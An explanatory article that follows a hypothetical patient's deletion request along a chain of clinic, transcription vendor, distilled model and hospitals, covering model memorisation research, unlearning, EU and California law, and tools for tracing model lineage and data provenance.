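# Can a deletion request reach every model trained on the data?

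## What a deletion request asks for, and the chain it has to travel

A deletion request is a person's legal demand that an organisation erase data about them. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) grants this right and calls it the right to erasure, though most people know it as the right to be forgotten. California and other places have similar rights. Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* describes the assumption behind such laws, which is that personal data is stored in records that someone can locate and erase.

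That assumption works well enough for a customer database. It works less well once an organisation has trained an AI model on the records, because the model is a separate object that contains no records but may still reproduce some of their contents. A company may also pass data to a supplier that trains a model on it, and a third company may build another model from that one. By the time somebody asks for deletion, the organisation that receives the request may control only a small part of the data and models it covers.

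### The clinic's letters

Suppose a clinic sends 100,000 patient letters to a transcription vendor, a company that turns doctors' dictation into text. The vendor takes an open base model, a general-purpose language model that anyone can download, and fine-tunes it on the letters, continuing its training on this smaller dataset so that it writes the way doctors do. The vendor licenses the fine-tuned model to a software firm. The firm distils it by training a much smaller model (the student) on the outputs of the larger one (the teacher), and hospitals install the student to draft their own letters. One patient, whose name and diagnosis appear in a few of the clinic's letters, then asks the clinic to delete her data.

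Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, map chains of this sort as a set of roles: data source, data provider, model developer, distributor, host (whoever runs the model) and user. One company often plays several of them. In the clinic's case the roles fall out like this:

| Who | Role | What they hold |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | The person the data is about | Her right to ask |
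| Clinic | Controller: it decides why and how the data is used, and must answer her | The original letters |
| Transcription vendor | Vendor to the clinic, and a model developer | Copies of the letters; the fine-tuned model |
| Maker of the base model | Model developer | A model that predates the letters |
| Software firm | Recipient, developer and distributor | The licensed model; the outputs it generated for distillation; the small model |
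| Hospitals | Hosts | Copies of the small model; perhaps logs of what it wrote |
| Hospital doctors | Users | The text they get back |

The maker of the base model has nothing from the letters, so the request doesn't need to go there. If the patient also appears on web pages that went into the base model, that is a separate matter. The software firm may never have received a letter, but it had to generate a large amount of text from the vendor's model to distil it, and that text could contain pieces of real letters.

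Besides fine-tuning and distillation, developers make derived models by merging, which combines the weights of two or more models into one, and by compression, which stores the weights less precisely or drops some. A fine-tuned, merged or compressed model starts from its parent's weights, so it can inherit what they retain of the training data. A distilled student normally starts from other weights, so the patient's letters can reach it only through the teacher's outputs.

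Graßhoff and colleagues say that companies in such a chain typically know little about anyone more than one step away. They call the untraced derivatives "models in the dark". The clinic presumably knows its vendor but may not know that the software firm exists, and the hospitals may not know about the clinic.

### How training stores a letter

A database stores each row at an address, so an administrator can find the patient's row and delete it without changing the others.

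A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that together turn a stretch of text into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Training software feeds the model a batch of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, calculates which direction of change in each weight would have reduced the error, and shifts the weights slightly that way. It then repeats the process with the next batch. The patient's letter shifts billions of weights slightly, and a great many other pieces of text shift the same weights before and after it. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, contrast this with a text file, where one can point to the 1s and 0s that make up the document. Even the people who built a model generally can't identify which parts of it correspond to a particular document.

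It is possible to be more exact about what a push does. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, split the change in a model's error on one passage into contributions from each text in the batch. Each contribution has the form

change in error = −(S × U × cos θ)

Here S is how sensitive the error on the passage is to changes in the weights, U is how far the text in question moves the weights, and θ is the angle between that movement and the direction that would most reduce the error. A text that moves the weights in the same direction as the passage does helps the model learn the passage, one that moves them in the opposite direction overwrites it, and one that moves them at right angles has no effect on it.

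They applied this to Pythia, a family of research models with public training data and saved checkpoints. Some passages that the finished model could recite occurred more than five times in the data. Updates from other text kept overwriting these, and repetition kept restoring them. The model also memorised some passages that occurred five times or fewer. Updates from the rest of the training data were at roughly right angles to these, so they persisted without being restored. So even if the patient appears in only a few letters, later training is not guaranteed to erase her details. The study covers 32 passages of each kind and simulates the updates at saved checkpoints, so it is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how often it operates.

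Sources differ on how widely one record's influence spreads through a model. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority, calls each record's contribution "diffuse". *Guess or Recall?* (2025), summarising earlier experiments, describes a memorised paragraph as distributed over numerous triggers and entangled with the model's general abilities. Eichin and colleagues found more structure. Most of the memorisation happened in the network's lower layers, and they could stop the trained model from reproducing the passages by altering a small set of weights.

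Knowing where a passage is concentrated in a model doesn't mean it can be removed without damaging the rest, though. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports that odd strings planted in the training data can be removed with little damage to the model, while removing naturally occurring text tends to make the model worse in general. A clinic letter probably falls somewhere in between, because it is routine medical prose with one unusual name in it.

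### What a model keeps

A model has memorised a passage when training has led it to assign that passage unusually high probability. Extraction means prompting the model to output that passage. Lemley and Cooper compare two novels in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Given a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the model produced a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book. Given the first few sentences of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, it produced plausible prose that wasn't Kadrey's. That prose did name the book's hero, James Stark, who was not in the prompt, though the model could have learned his name from reviews or fan pages. Similarly, a model that never reproduces a patient's letter might still reveal her name and diagnosis.

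Failing to extract a text from a model is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that Llama 3.1 70B assigns to passages of *The Da Vinci Code* and compared it with the same measurement for a later book by the same author, which the model cannot have memorised. By this comparison, the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, though only 12.3% of it would reliably come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Much of the rest is in the weights, but nobody could plausibly elicit it by sampling.

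Famous novels are an extreme case. The same researchers tested more ordinary text with OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training set, and found that it reproduced the next 50 tokens verbatim for 0.74% of sampled Wikipedia passages.

Most records seem to leave very little detectable trace in a model. The standard check is membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given record was in the training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to run one of the strongest such tests under favorable conditions. They scored it by how often it ranks a training text above an outside text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Under ordinary training conditions, the score stayed below 0.7. Repetition raised the score from 0.620, when they trained a small model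 once on all the data, to 0.744, when they trained it twice on half the data. Their largest models had about a billion weights, so the results may not apply to much bigger ones.

The vendor's model is among the riskier cases, because fine-tuning usually runs several times over a small dataset. The closest real parallel is in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025), which describes fine-tuning Llama 3 models to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. When prompted with text from those records, one model reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information, the identifying details covered by US health privacy rules: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of these items are less sensitive than the total suggests, since an age alone identifies nobody and the name in the paper's sample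 belongs to a doctor signing a report. But they came from real records, which the model memorized as a side effect of learning to diagnose.

Removing identifiers before training would have only partly helped. In 200 outputs they read by hand, Li and colleagues found 30 identifiers that an automatic detection tool had missed, though 23 of these gave only a patient's gender. They also found 98 other sensitive details that fall outside the standard definition of an identifier, such as a history of substance use or a death in the family.

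Further training also did not reliably remove text that a model had already memorised. Meditron-7B, a medical model, was tested before and after an extra round of fine-tuning. Of the 50-token passages from the earlier training texts that at least one version reproduced, both versions reproduced between 50% and 87%, depending on the texts and the prompt length. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model should therefore expect to inherit some of its memorised text.

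### What "deleted" can mean

Suppose the clinic writes back to the patient that it has deleted her data. It could mean any of three things.

It could mean that the clinic, the vendor and anyone else with her letters have erased their stored copies. This is deletion in the ordinary database sense, and it leaves every trained model unchanged.

It could mean that the model behaves as if her letters had never been in the training data. Retraining without them is the surest way to achieve this. Methods that adjust the existing weights take less compute but offer weaker assurance.

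Or it could mean that the model's outputs no longer show her data to anyone. A company can do this without changing the model's weights by adding an output filter, software that catches her name before it reaches the user. CNIL treats filters as an alternative for when retraining isn't possible or would be disproportionate, and says that they do not delete data from the model itself. It also recommends that controllers tell people whether they have read a request as covering the training data or the model, which suggests that the ambiguity arises in practice.

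*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that suppressing outputs is no substitute for removing training data, and that removing training data does not guarantee anything about outputs. In the paper's example, a developer retrains a model without a particular phone number, but the new model may still generate that number because it learned from other phone numbers. The problem is harder to dismiss with health data. Stanford Law School points out that relatives share genetic patterns, so a model can retain what it learned from a patient's siblings after her own record is gone.

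The three can also conflict. A filter that blocks the patient by name has to store her name, as Bogen and colleagues note of filters generally. And a vendor that erased all 100,000 letters after training can't retrain the model without hers, because it no longer has the others.

Some apparent failures of deletion come from a document store rather than the model's weights. Many products search such a store before the model answers. If a hospital's system does this and a letter about the patient turns up in an answer, the letter may have come from the store, where deleting it is an ordinary database job. CNIL warns that people can mistake data retrieved from a store for data held in the model, and so send their request to the wrong company.

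What each holder can do for the patient therefore varies. The vendor can erase its copies of her letters fairly easily. Removing her data from its model may require repeating the fine-tuning, which would not change the copy that the software firm has already licensed. The firm may have no letters to erase, only generated text and a student model whose contents it can't easily verify. The hospitals could switch on a filter if someone tells them whom to filter. The patient can prompt the hospitals' model to see whether her name appears, but her data could still be in the model even if it doesn't. The question is which of the three kinds of deletion each holder can achieve, and who could tell whether it had.

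## Deciding whether the law requires deletion from a model

Suppose the clinic is in the EU. The GDPR has no special rule for trained models and does not clearly define deletion. According to Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era*, past cases have accepted anonymising data, purging it and delisting it as forms of erasure, depending on the circumstances.

The patient can require the company to delete her data from a model, and not just from its files, only if she has a legal ground for erasure, the model contains personal data, the company can find her data in it, and the remedy isn't disproportionate. If any of these conditions isn't met, she may still have a claim to have the stored letters deleted.

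### Grounds for erasure

A person can demand erasure under Article 17(1) if any of the following holds:

- The company no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for.
- The person withdraws consent, and the company has no other legal basis.
- The person objects, and the company has no overriding reason to continue.
- The company processed the data unlawfully.
- Another law requires the company to erase the data.
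- The company collected the data from a child through an online service.

Article 17(3) lets a company refuse a deletion request if it needs the data for freedom of expression, a legal duty, public health, legal claims, or research that deletion would seriously impair.

Clinics usually have a legal duty to keep medical records for some years, so the clinic can probably refuse to erase its original letters. But that duty is to keep a record of the patient's treatment, and it doesn't justify training a dictation product. She may therefore have a stronger claim to deletion from the model than to deletion of the letters.

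A vendor that types up letters on the clinic's instructions answers to the clinic. If it decides to train its own product on them, it becomes a controller for the training and needs its own legal basis. AI developers often rely on "legitimate interest", as Cornelißen notes in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), though lawyers dispute how much it covers. This basis requires no consent, but the company has to weigh its interest against those of the people in the data, who have a right to object. For health data, the vendor also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9, such as the patient's explicit consent. If no exception applies, the training was unlawful and she has a ground for requesting deletion.

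If she did give consent, she can withdraw it. That gives her a ground for deletion from then on but doesn't make the earlier training unlawful. The wording of the consent form matters because CNIL accepts that an organisation need not keep identifying data just to let people withdraw later, if it told them so and they agreed. For example, the form could warn them that the organisation couldn't erase what the model had stored.

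### Whether the model contains personal data

If a model contains no personal data, a person's deletion rights apply only to the dataset. European regulators have disagreed about whether models do contain it. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority published a discussion paper arguing that large language models store no personal data, because the fragments of words they hold, and the numerical relations between them, don't refer to a particular person. The authority concluded that people could exercise their rights over an AI system's inputs and outputs but not over the model, and that unlawful training would not by itself make later use of the model unlawful.

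The Irish authority, noting that national regulators had no common position, put the question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which they all sit. The answer came in December 2024, in EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The board rejected the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. Its reply to an argument like Hamburg's is that information can relate to a person even when someone has encoded it in a form that hides the connection, and that model weights are a case of this. But it didn't adopt the opposite rule either. A regulator has to assess each model, and may treat it as anonymous only if both of these are insignificant:

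- the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods;
- the likelihood of obtaining such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

The regulator has to consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people from the model. Which means are likely depends on how unusual the training records are, who can access the model, what else those people know, and how much time and money they would need. A model that anyone can download therefore has to be more resistant to such attempts than a model that only the company's employees can use.

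A company that claims its model is anonymous has to supply the evidence. It can show how it selected and filtered its data, whether it used differential privacy (a training method that limits how much any one record can change the model), and the results of test attacks on the model. The EDPB warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the test covered. If the company's documents don't support the claim, the regulator can treat that as a breach in itself.

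This test covers what people can get out of a model, which is narrower than what the model has memorised. Memorised personal data might not count if nobody could plausibly elicit it, as with much of the novel that Cooper and colleagues tested. This is arguable, because someone who has the weights and already knows the text could still measure how much of it the model has memorised, and the EDPB wants regulators to consider direct access.

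The test is strict in one respect, because the likelihood has to be insignificant for every person in the training data. The patient doesn't have to show that the model memorised her, because the whole model falls under the GDPR if people can extract memorised data about even one other patient. A model like the one Li and colleagues fine-tuned on hospital records would have little chance of passing.

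Courts could still adopt Hamburg's view, because the EDPB's opinion guides regulators but doesn't bind courts. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026), a critical account of the EDPB's growing role, points out that the EU's General Court dismissed a challenge to a different EDPB opinion because that opinion had no binding legal effects. An appeal was pending. Still, CNIL's guidance applies the EDPB's test and goes further, treating large language models trained on public sources as generally not anonymous because they can provide information about people, especially public figures.

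### Finding the person in the model

Once a model counts as personal data, the company still has to work out whether it contains anything about this patient. Under Article 11, a company that doesn't need to know who is in its data has no duty to acquire or keep extra information just to find out. If it can show that it is unable to identify her, it can say so in its answer.

CNIL applies this to models. Sometimes a person's presence in a model is obvious, for instance because the developer designed the model to output its training data. Otherwise, CNIL says, a controller can show that it is unable to identify people within its model, since no current method can find everything a model has memorised about someone.

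CNIL recommends that a company tell the person requesting deletion what further information would help it find her data. If the company still has the training data, it should look for her data there, then check whether the model has memorised what it finds. If it no longer has the training data, it can work out from the type of data what the model is likely to have memorised, and query the model for that. A developer that trained on web pages may ask the person for the prompts that she thinks reveal her data. If the search is inconclusive, CNIL wants the company to tell her that the model may still have memorised her data.

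Asking the patient for prompts puts a lot of the work on her, and she may never have used the vendor's model. But her right of access entitles her to a copy of her data, which CNIL suggests people use for testing. She could give the model the first half of a letter and see whether it produces the rest. The result would need careful reading, because a model can produce a plausible diagnosis from patterns in other people's letters.

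Graßhoff and colleagues worry that controllers could use "we can't identify you" as a loophole. They also see obstacles to requiring more. Some of the best-developed audits require planting artificial records in the training data, which only the developer can do, and attacking a model to find one person may expose others. But they overstate Article 11 when they call it a prohibition on collecting extra information. The article only releases controllers from having to collect it, and if a person offers the information herself, the controller has to consider it.

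Whether a company can credibly claim that it can't identify someone depends on what data it kept. A vendor with 100,000 letters on its servers can search them for a name in seconds. It would have trouble arguing that it can't identify the person, even if it doesn't know exactly what the model retained.

### Whether removal is proportionate

CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure would do against the company's freedom to conduct a business. The effect on that freedom depends on how feasible the remedy is, how much computing, staff and money it requires, and its environmental impact.

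In the first case, a large language model trained on many public sources correctly tells users what offices certain public figures hold. One of these public figures asks the developer to erase her from the model. Retraining would be very expensive, and CNIL says the developer may in principle refuse.

In the second example, a developer has trained a model for insurance companies on real claims. The model isn't anonymous, because making it anonymous would have hurt its performance. A claimant who hadn't objected to being in the training data discovers that certain questions make the model output the financial settlement of his claim. The controller must in principle propose ways to meet his request.

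The public figure's information is accurate, already public and about a public role, and the model is very expensive to retrain. The claimant's information is private, he has seen the model output it, and a specialised model is presumably cheaper to retrain. Because the examples differ in all these ways, they don't settle what happens when private information turns up in a very expensive model. Even the claimant may have to accept an output filter instead of retraining if the controller can show that the filter is robust.

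Juliussen and colleagues, as quoted by Graßhoff and colleagues, take a stricter view. They argue that full retraining is the only unlearning method with a theoretically proven guarantee. They conclude that Article 17 provides a legal basis for requesting it, and that companies should carry out such requests to comply fully.

The wording of Article 17 gives them some support. It mentions cost only in connection with telling other controllers about data that a company has made public, and does not qualify the duty to erase in the same way. CNIL bases its balancing exercise largely on the right to object, under which a company may continue processing if it has compelling legitimate grounds. That test fits a person's objection to otherwise lawful training, but it fits less well where the company never had a legal basis, or where the person has withdrawn the consent that was its only basis. CNIL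 can answer that the GDPR also requires respect for other rights, including the freedom to conduct a business, but it is harder to see why that freedom should protect the results of unlawful training.

The technical half of the argument is weaker. Graßhoff and colleagues note that exact unlearning algorithms generally come with formal guarantees, and some of these avoid retraining the whole model. For a fine-tuned model, retraining can mean going back to the base model and repeating the fine-tuning without the patient's letters, which normally costs a small fraction of what it cost to build the base model. A company in the vendor's position therefore can't use the same excuse as a company that would have to train a model from scratch.

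Whatever the company decides, it must respond as soon as possible and within one month at the latest. It can take two more months if the request is complex or it has received many, provided that it tells the person. CNIL lets companies handle requests together in a periodic retraining. If the next retraining falls outside the three-month limit, the company can use a filter until then. CNIL also says that companies may have to grant requests they can now refuse once the technology for finding or removing data improves.

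### If the training was unlawful

The EDPB's opinion also describes three scenarios for what happens to a model after a developer has trained it on personal data without a legal basis.

In scenario 1, the model retains personal data and the same company continues to process that data by using the model. The regulator decides case by case how far the original breach of the law affects this later use. If it orders the company to delete the data, the company can't continue processing that data in the model. If the company relies on legitimate interest to run the model, the earlier breach counts against it when the regulator weighs the company's interests against those of the people whose data is in the model.

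In scenario 2, the model retains personal data and a different company uses it. That company has to show that its own use is lawful, and the EDPB expects it to have appropriately checked how the developer trained the model, including where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. The greater the risk to the people in the training data, the more thorough the check has to be. A firm licensing a model trained on medical letters would need to check more thoroughly than one licensing a model trained on weather reports.

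In scenario 3, the developer anonymises the model before anyone uses it. The GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, and the original breach doesn't affect that use. The GDPR still covers new personal data that users type in, and the regulator can still act against the developer over the training. Merely claiming that the model is anonymous isn't enough. Even so, passing the anonymity test brings a large benefit, so a developer with a doubtful dataset has a strong incentive to claim that its model passes.

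A regulator that finds a breach can fine the company, temporarily restrict the processing or order the company to erase the affected part of the dataset. Where partial erasure isn't possible, it can order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model. The EDPB says such orders must be proportionate, taking into account the risk to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data and the technical and financial feasibility. The regulator may also consider whether retraining would fix the problem. Cost can therefore limit what the regulator orders even after unlawful training, but it doesn't give the company a right to refuse.

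### California's approach

California addresses personal data in models by statute. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents have a business delete personal information that it collected from them. In 2024, AB 1008 amended the act's definition of personal information to clarify that it can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems capable of outputting it. The change took effect in January 2025.

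A Californian company therefore can't rely on Hamburg's argument that a model, by its nature, can't contain personal information. Under the amendment, as in the EDPB's test, it matters whether the information can come out of the model. But the amendment sets no threshold comparable to "insignificant" likelihood, and it doesn't specify what a business must do to delete information from a model.

The deletion right is also narrower than the European one. It covers information that the business collected from the consumer, so a company that got the patient's data from somebody else may not have to delete it. It applies only to businesses above certain thresholds and excludes publicly available information. Businesses have 45 days to respond, which they can extend by another 45. The act largely exempts medical information that state and federal health privacy laws already cover, so if the clinic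 were in Los Angeles, the patient probably couldn't use this right to have her letters deleted.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament summarises the package in *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Three of the amendments would affect deletion from models.

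The Commission wanted information to count as personal only for an organisation that can itself identify the person. A company far down the chain could then have argued that, for its purposes, a model held no personal data. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject the change (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states, kept the existing definition in the negotiating position it agreed on 21 October 2026, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

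The Commission also wanted to state expressly that companies may develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest. This would make it harder for people to claim erasure on the ground that training was unlawful. According to Barczentewicz, the Commission paired this provision with an unconditional right to object, which would have given people a ground for erasure that didn't depend on their situation. A Council draft from May dropped both. The October text restores the legal basis as Article 88bis, but noyb's *AI* (2026) says it refers only to the ordinary right to object, which applies anyway.

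noyb, a privacy campaign group, calls the result "digital expropriation" and reads it as making AI training lawful almost automatically. That may overstate it. When the EDPB and EDPS reviewed the Commission's version, they concluded that companies would still have to carry out the usual balancing test, as the group itself reported in noyb's *Digital Omnibus*.

The remaining amendment concerns sensitive data, such as health data, that ends up in AI training. Under the May draft, as Barczentewicz describes it, companies would have to erase such data once they identified it. If erasure was impossible or manifestly disproportionate, for example because a model had memorised the data, they would instead have to protect it against further processing, inference and disclosure. That would add something close to CNIL's approach to the GDPR. But the amendment would cover only "incidental and residual"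 sensitive data, and a vendor that trains on medical letters isn't collecting health data incidentally.

None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Parliament, the Council and the Commission will then negotiate.

### The patient's request at each link

The clinic has no model and can probably keep the originals for as long as medical record rules require, but it has to answer her within the deadline.

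Her case is strongest against the vendor. The training was unlawful unless she explicitly consented to it or another Article 9 exception applied. A model fine-tuned on named patients' letters is unlikely to pass the anonymity test, and her diagnosis is at least as sensitive as an insurance settlement. If the vendor still has the letters, it can find hers, prompt the model with them, and repeat the fine-tuning without them. In that case, the law probably requires removal from the model under both CNIL's standard and Juliussen's. If the vendor deleted all the letters after training, the answer is less clear, because CNIL doesn't require companies to keep training data just so they can retrain. The vendor could still filter the outputs, or withdraw the model and start again from the base model.

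If she also appears on web pages that went into the base model, she would need to make a separate request to its maker. Any health details on those pages would strengthen her request. The EDPB cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without being able to separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban on processing sensitive data, unless an exception applies. But retraining a base model is about the most expensive remedy there is, and CNIL's two examples don't settle a case like hers, where a private person's data is in a very costly model.

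The software firm holds two models. Its copy of the vendor's model contains whatever the original contains, and scenario 2 applies, so the firm should have asked what the vendor trained it on. The firm has no letters to search, so it has a better argument that it can't find her, at least until she supplies some text. The student model needs its own assessment. Graßhoff and colleagues stress that the assessment depends on what a given model has stored, whatever its training data contained. If the student reveals nothing about any patient, her rights don't extend to it, even if the vendor broke the law. If it does reveal something, the firm is responsible for it. The text that the firm generated for distillation is an ordinary dataset, so she can ask for erasure there regardless of what the student contains.

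The hospitals are responsible for their own use of the student model. If it isn't anonymous, they too have to show that they made an appropriate check of how its developer trained it. That would mean tracing the model back through the firm and the vendor to the clinic. The hospitals can't retrain it, so they would depend on the firm for a corrected version.

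## Finding out where the data went

Nobody can remove the patient's data from a model they don't know exists. To trace one of her letters, someone has to work out which datasets contain a copy, which models were trained on those datasets, and which models other companies then built from those. The records tend to become less complete at each step.

### From the letter to the dataset

The vendor's best tool is a record-level index, a table with one row per letter that lists the letter's reference number, where it came from, which versions of the dataset include it and which training runs used those versions. The vendor can then find the patient with one search. The table includes training runs because developers usually hold some records back for testing and discard others as duplicates, so having her letter on file doesn't establish that any model learned from it.

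The index can also store a hash of each letter, a short code that software calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single character gives a different one. The clinic can hash the patient's letters and send the vendor only the codes, so the vendor can look for matches without receiving the text again. But if the vendor stripped the letterhead or cut the letters into chunks before hashing them, nothing will match. Fuzzy hashes, which give similar codes to similar texts, can catch edited copies, but they may also match another patient's letter, because two routine letters may differ by little more than the name.

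None of this helps much with the text the software firm generated for distillation. If the vendor's model reproduced part of her letter in that text, the copy has no reference number and probably no matching hash. The firm would have to search for her name or for distinctive phrases.

A developer can index web data by page address instead of by person. CNIL gives the example of a scraped dataset too large to search easily by keyword. The developer could ask the person making the request for the addresses of the pages about her, then look them up in an index like the one for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This finds the pages she knows about but misses copies of the same text on other sites.

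### Model pages and family trees

The vendor should know from its own logs which models it trained on the letters. An outsider has to rely on what developers publish. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, is the best place to see how well that works. A model there can have a model card, which is the developer's description, and a metadata field called "base_model", which names the model it came from. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out that this field is optional and nobody verifies it.

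Researchers use the field to build family trees of models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) shows one for IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 146 derivatives across five generations. If everyone filled in the field correctly, a developer who found a problem in one model could list every public model derived from it.

Most model pages don't record a parent. For *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected metadata for all 2,556,240 models on the site as of 3 February 2026. They looked for a parent in each model's tags, then in several other fields if the tags had none, and found one for 750,495 models, or about 29%. Some of the other 71% have no parent to record because they were trained from scratch. The share was similar in early 2025, when *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's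 Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) put it at under 30% of some 1.5 million models.

Sometimes the parent's name appears elsewhere on the model's page. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a method that ignores the metadata and picks the first model named in the text of the card. On 2,055 derived models whose parents were known, it picked the right parent 54.2% of the time, compared with 44.2% for a method that predicts links from the shape of the family tree. Cards for models with no recorded parent are probably less informative. Training software can also record the parent's name by accident. For example, the configuration file of a chatbot called rockchatbot still contains the name of the Microsoft model that its developer loaded.

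Records also often omit how a developer made one model from another. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) found that developers had left this blank for more than half of the models in its January 2025 data. The researchers trained a classifier to infer it from configuration files and tags, which raised the number of chains they could follow from 31,795 to 131,788. The extra chains rest on predictions, so they are useful for finding models to investigate but are poor evidence of how those models were made.

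The trees also have no category for distillation. Wei and colleagues sort derivations into fine-tunes, adapters (small add-ons that leave the parent's weights unchanged), compressed copies and merges. If the software firm published its student model and named a parent, it might well name the model whose weights it started from rather than the teacher, and the resulting tree would not connect the student to the patient's letters.

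Even a complete tree of models wouldn't show what data went into them. Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of models had a card, but a parent's card was about twice as long as its child's. The dataset name that developers recorded most often was "imagefolder", a generic label for a folder of images. Disclosure is also getting worse among the models people download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study by Hugging Face and the Data Provenance Initiative (a research group that audits AI training data), used the site's complete download history. It found that models whose developers disclosed available training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% by 2025.

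### Parts lists and signed records

Software companies already document what is inside a product with a software bill of materials, a machine-readable parts list that security teams use to find which of their products contain a faulty component. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI as well. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 90 contributors added 36 fields for models and datasets to SPDX. The Linux Foundation released the extended version in April 2024. The fields cover where a dataset came from, who supplied it, whether it contains sensitive data and how it was anonymised.

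In the clinic's case, the vendor's parts list would include the base model and the letters, with the clinic as supplier. The software firm's list would include the vendor's model. A hospital could then follow the lists back to the clinic, but it would learn only that the clinic supplied a dataset, not whose letters were in it.

The patient's request has to go the other way, from a model to whatever somebody later made from it, and a parts list records only what went into a model. To find the student model, the vendor would need to search other companies' lists for its own model's name. Hugging Face can reverse the links because it hosts both the parent and child models, but no such collection exists for models that companies license privately.

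Little information is also available to put in the lists. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a tool to generate CycloneDX lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. Every list had the required structure, but the average score was 54.31 on the tool's own scale of 0 to 100, and the highest was 68.7. Only 39.35% of the lists named a dataset. Nearly all had something in the description field, but only 211 had a real description instead of placeholder text. The field for sensitive personal information was empty in every list. This may partly reflect the tool, because the field for intended use was also always empty, even though developers often describe intended use in their model cards.

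A complete list of training data can still be wrong. *AIBoMGen* (2026) notes that common training platforms such as Google Colab and AWS SageMaker have no built-in way to track which data a developer used, so others have to trust the developer's account. Under its proposal, the platform would create the record during training by hashing the dataset, saving the settings and adding a digital signature, so that anyone could detect a later edit.

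*TAIBOM* (2025) proposes signed records that also include each dataset's source address and access time, and link the dataset to the training settings and the finished model. It criticizes SPDX for having no proper way to describe where data came from, which seems too harsh given the fields that Rajbahadur and colleagues list. But it also criticizes the existing formats for not distinguishing training data from test data. That distinction matters to the patient because her letter never changed the weights if the vendor used it only to test the finished model.

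A signature shows who made the record and that nobody has altered it since, but it can't show that the record is complete. If an employee had already fine-tuned the model on other letters on an unmonitored machine, the platform would accurately record the later run but omit the earlier one.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

If the documentation is missing but the clinic suspects that the hospitals' model came from the vendor's, several statistical tests can check the models themselves for signs that one was derived from the other.

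The simplest needs only the models' outputs. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send both models the same short random prompts, avoiding ones with an obvious continuation, and compare the next token each model produces:

similarity = prompts on which both models give the same next token ÷ all prompts

Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the tester measures how often the suspect agrees with a set of unrelated control models. The tester reports descent only if the suspect agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than with any control. On more than 600 models from Hugging Face, 90–95% of the pairs the test flagged were related, and it found 80–90% of the related pairs. The test can miss a heavily fine-tuned model, and it can wrongly link two models that learned from similar data.

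The test did much worse in a harder trial. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, ran it on 770 pairs drawn from 56 models, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated pairs. The test found only 19.4% of the related pairs. Formatting seems to be the main reason. They often queried the parent with plain text and the suspect through a chat format, which changed the suspect's wording. When they used plain text for both, the test did well again.

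Their own test, Stemma, found 87.8% at the same threshold. It looks for shared mistakes, much as scholars work out which manuscript a scribe copied from. From 3,000 multiple-choice exam questions, it selects 40 that the parent model consistently and confidently gets wrong, and on which an unrelated model rarely gives the same wrong answer. It then asks the suspect model these questions with the options in different orders, and counts how often the suspect picks the parent's answer. In one example, a fine-tuned Qwen model matched its parent on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated Qwen model matched on 10. The check takes under a minute. However, Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody has altered the suspect to evade the test, and they warn against using the score as the only basis for an accusation.

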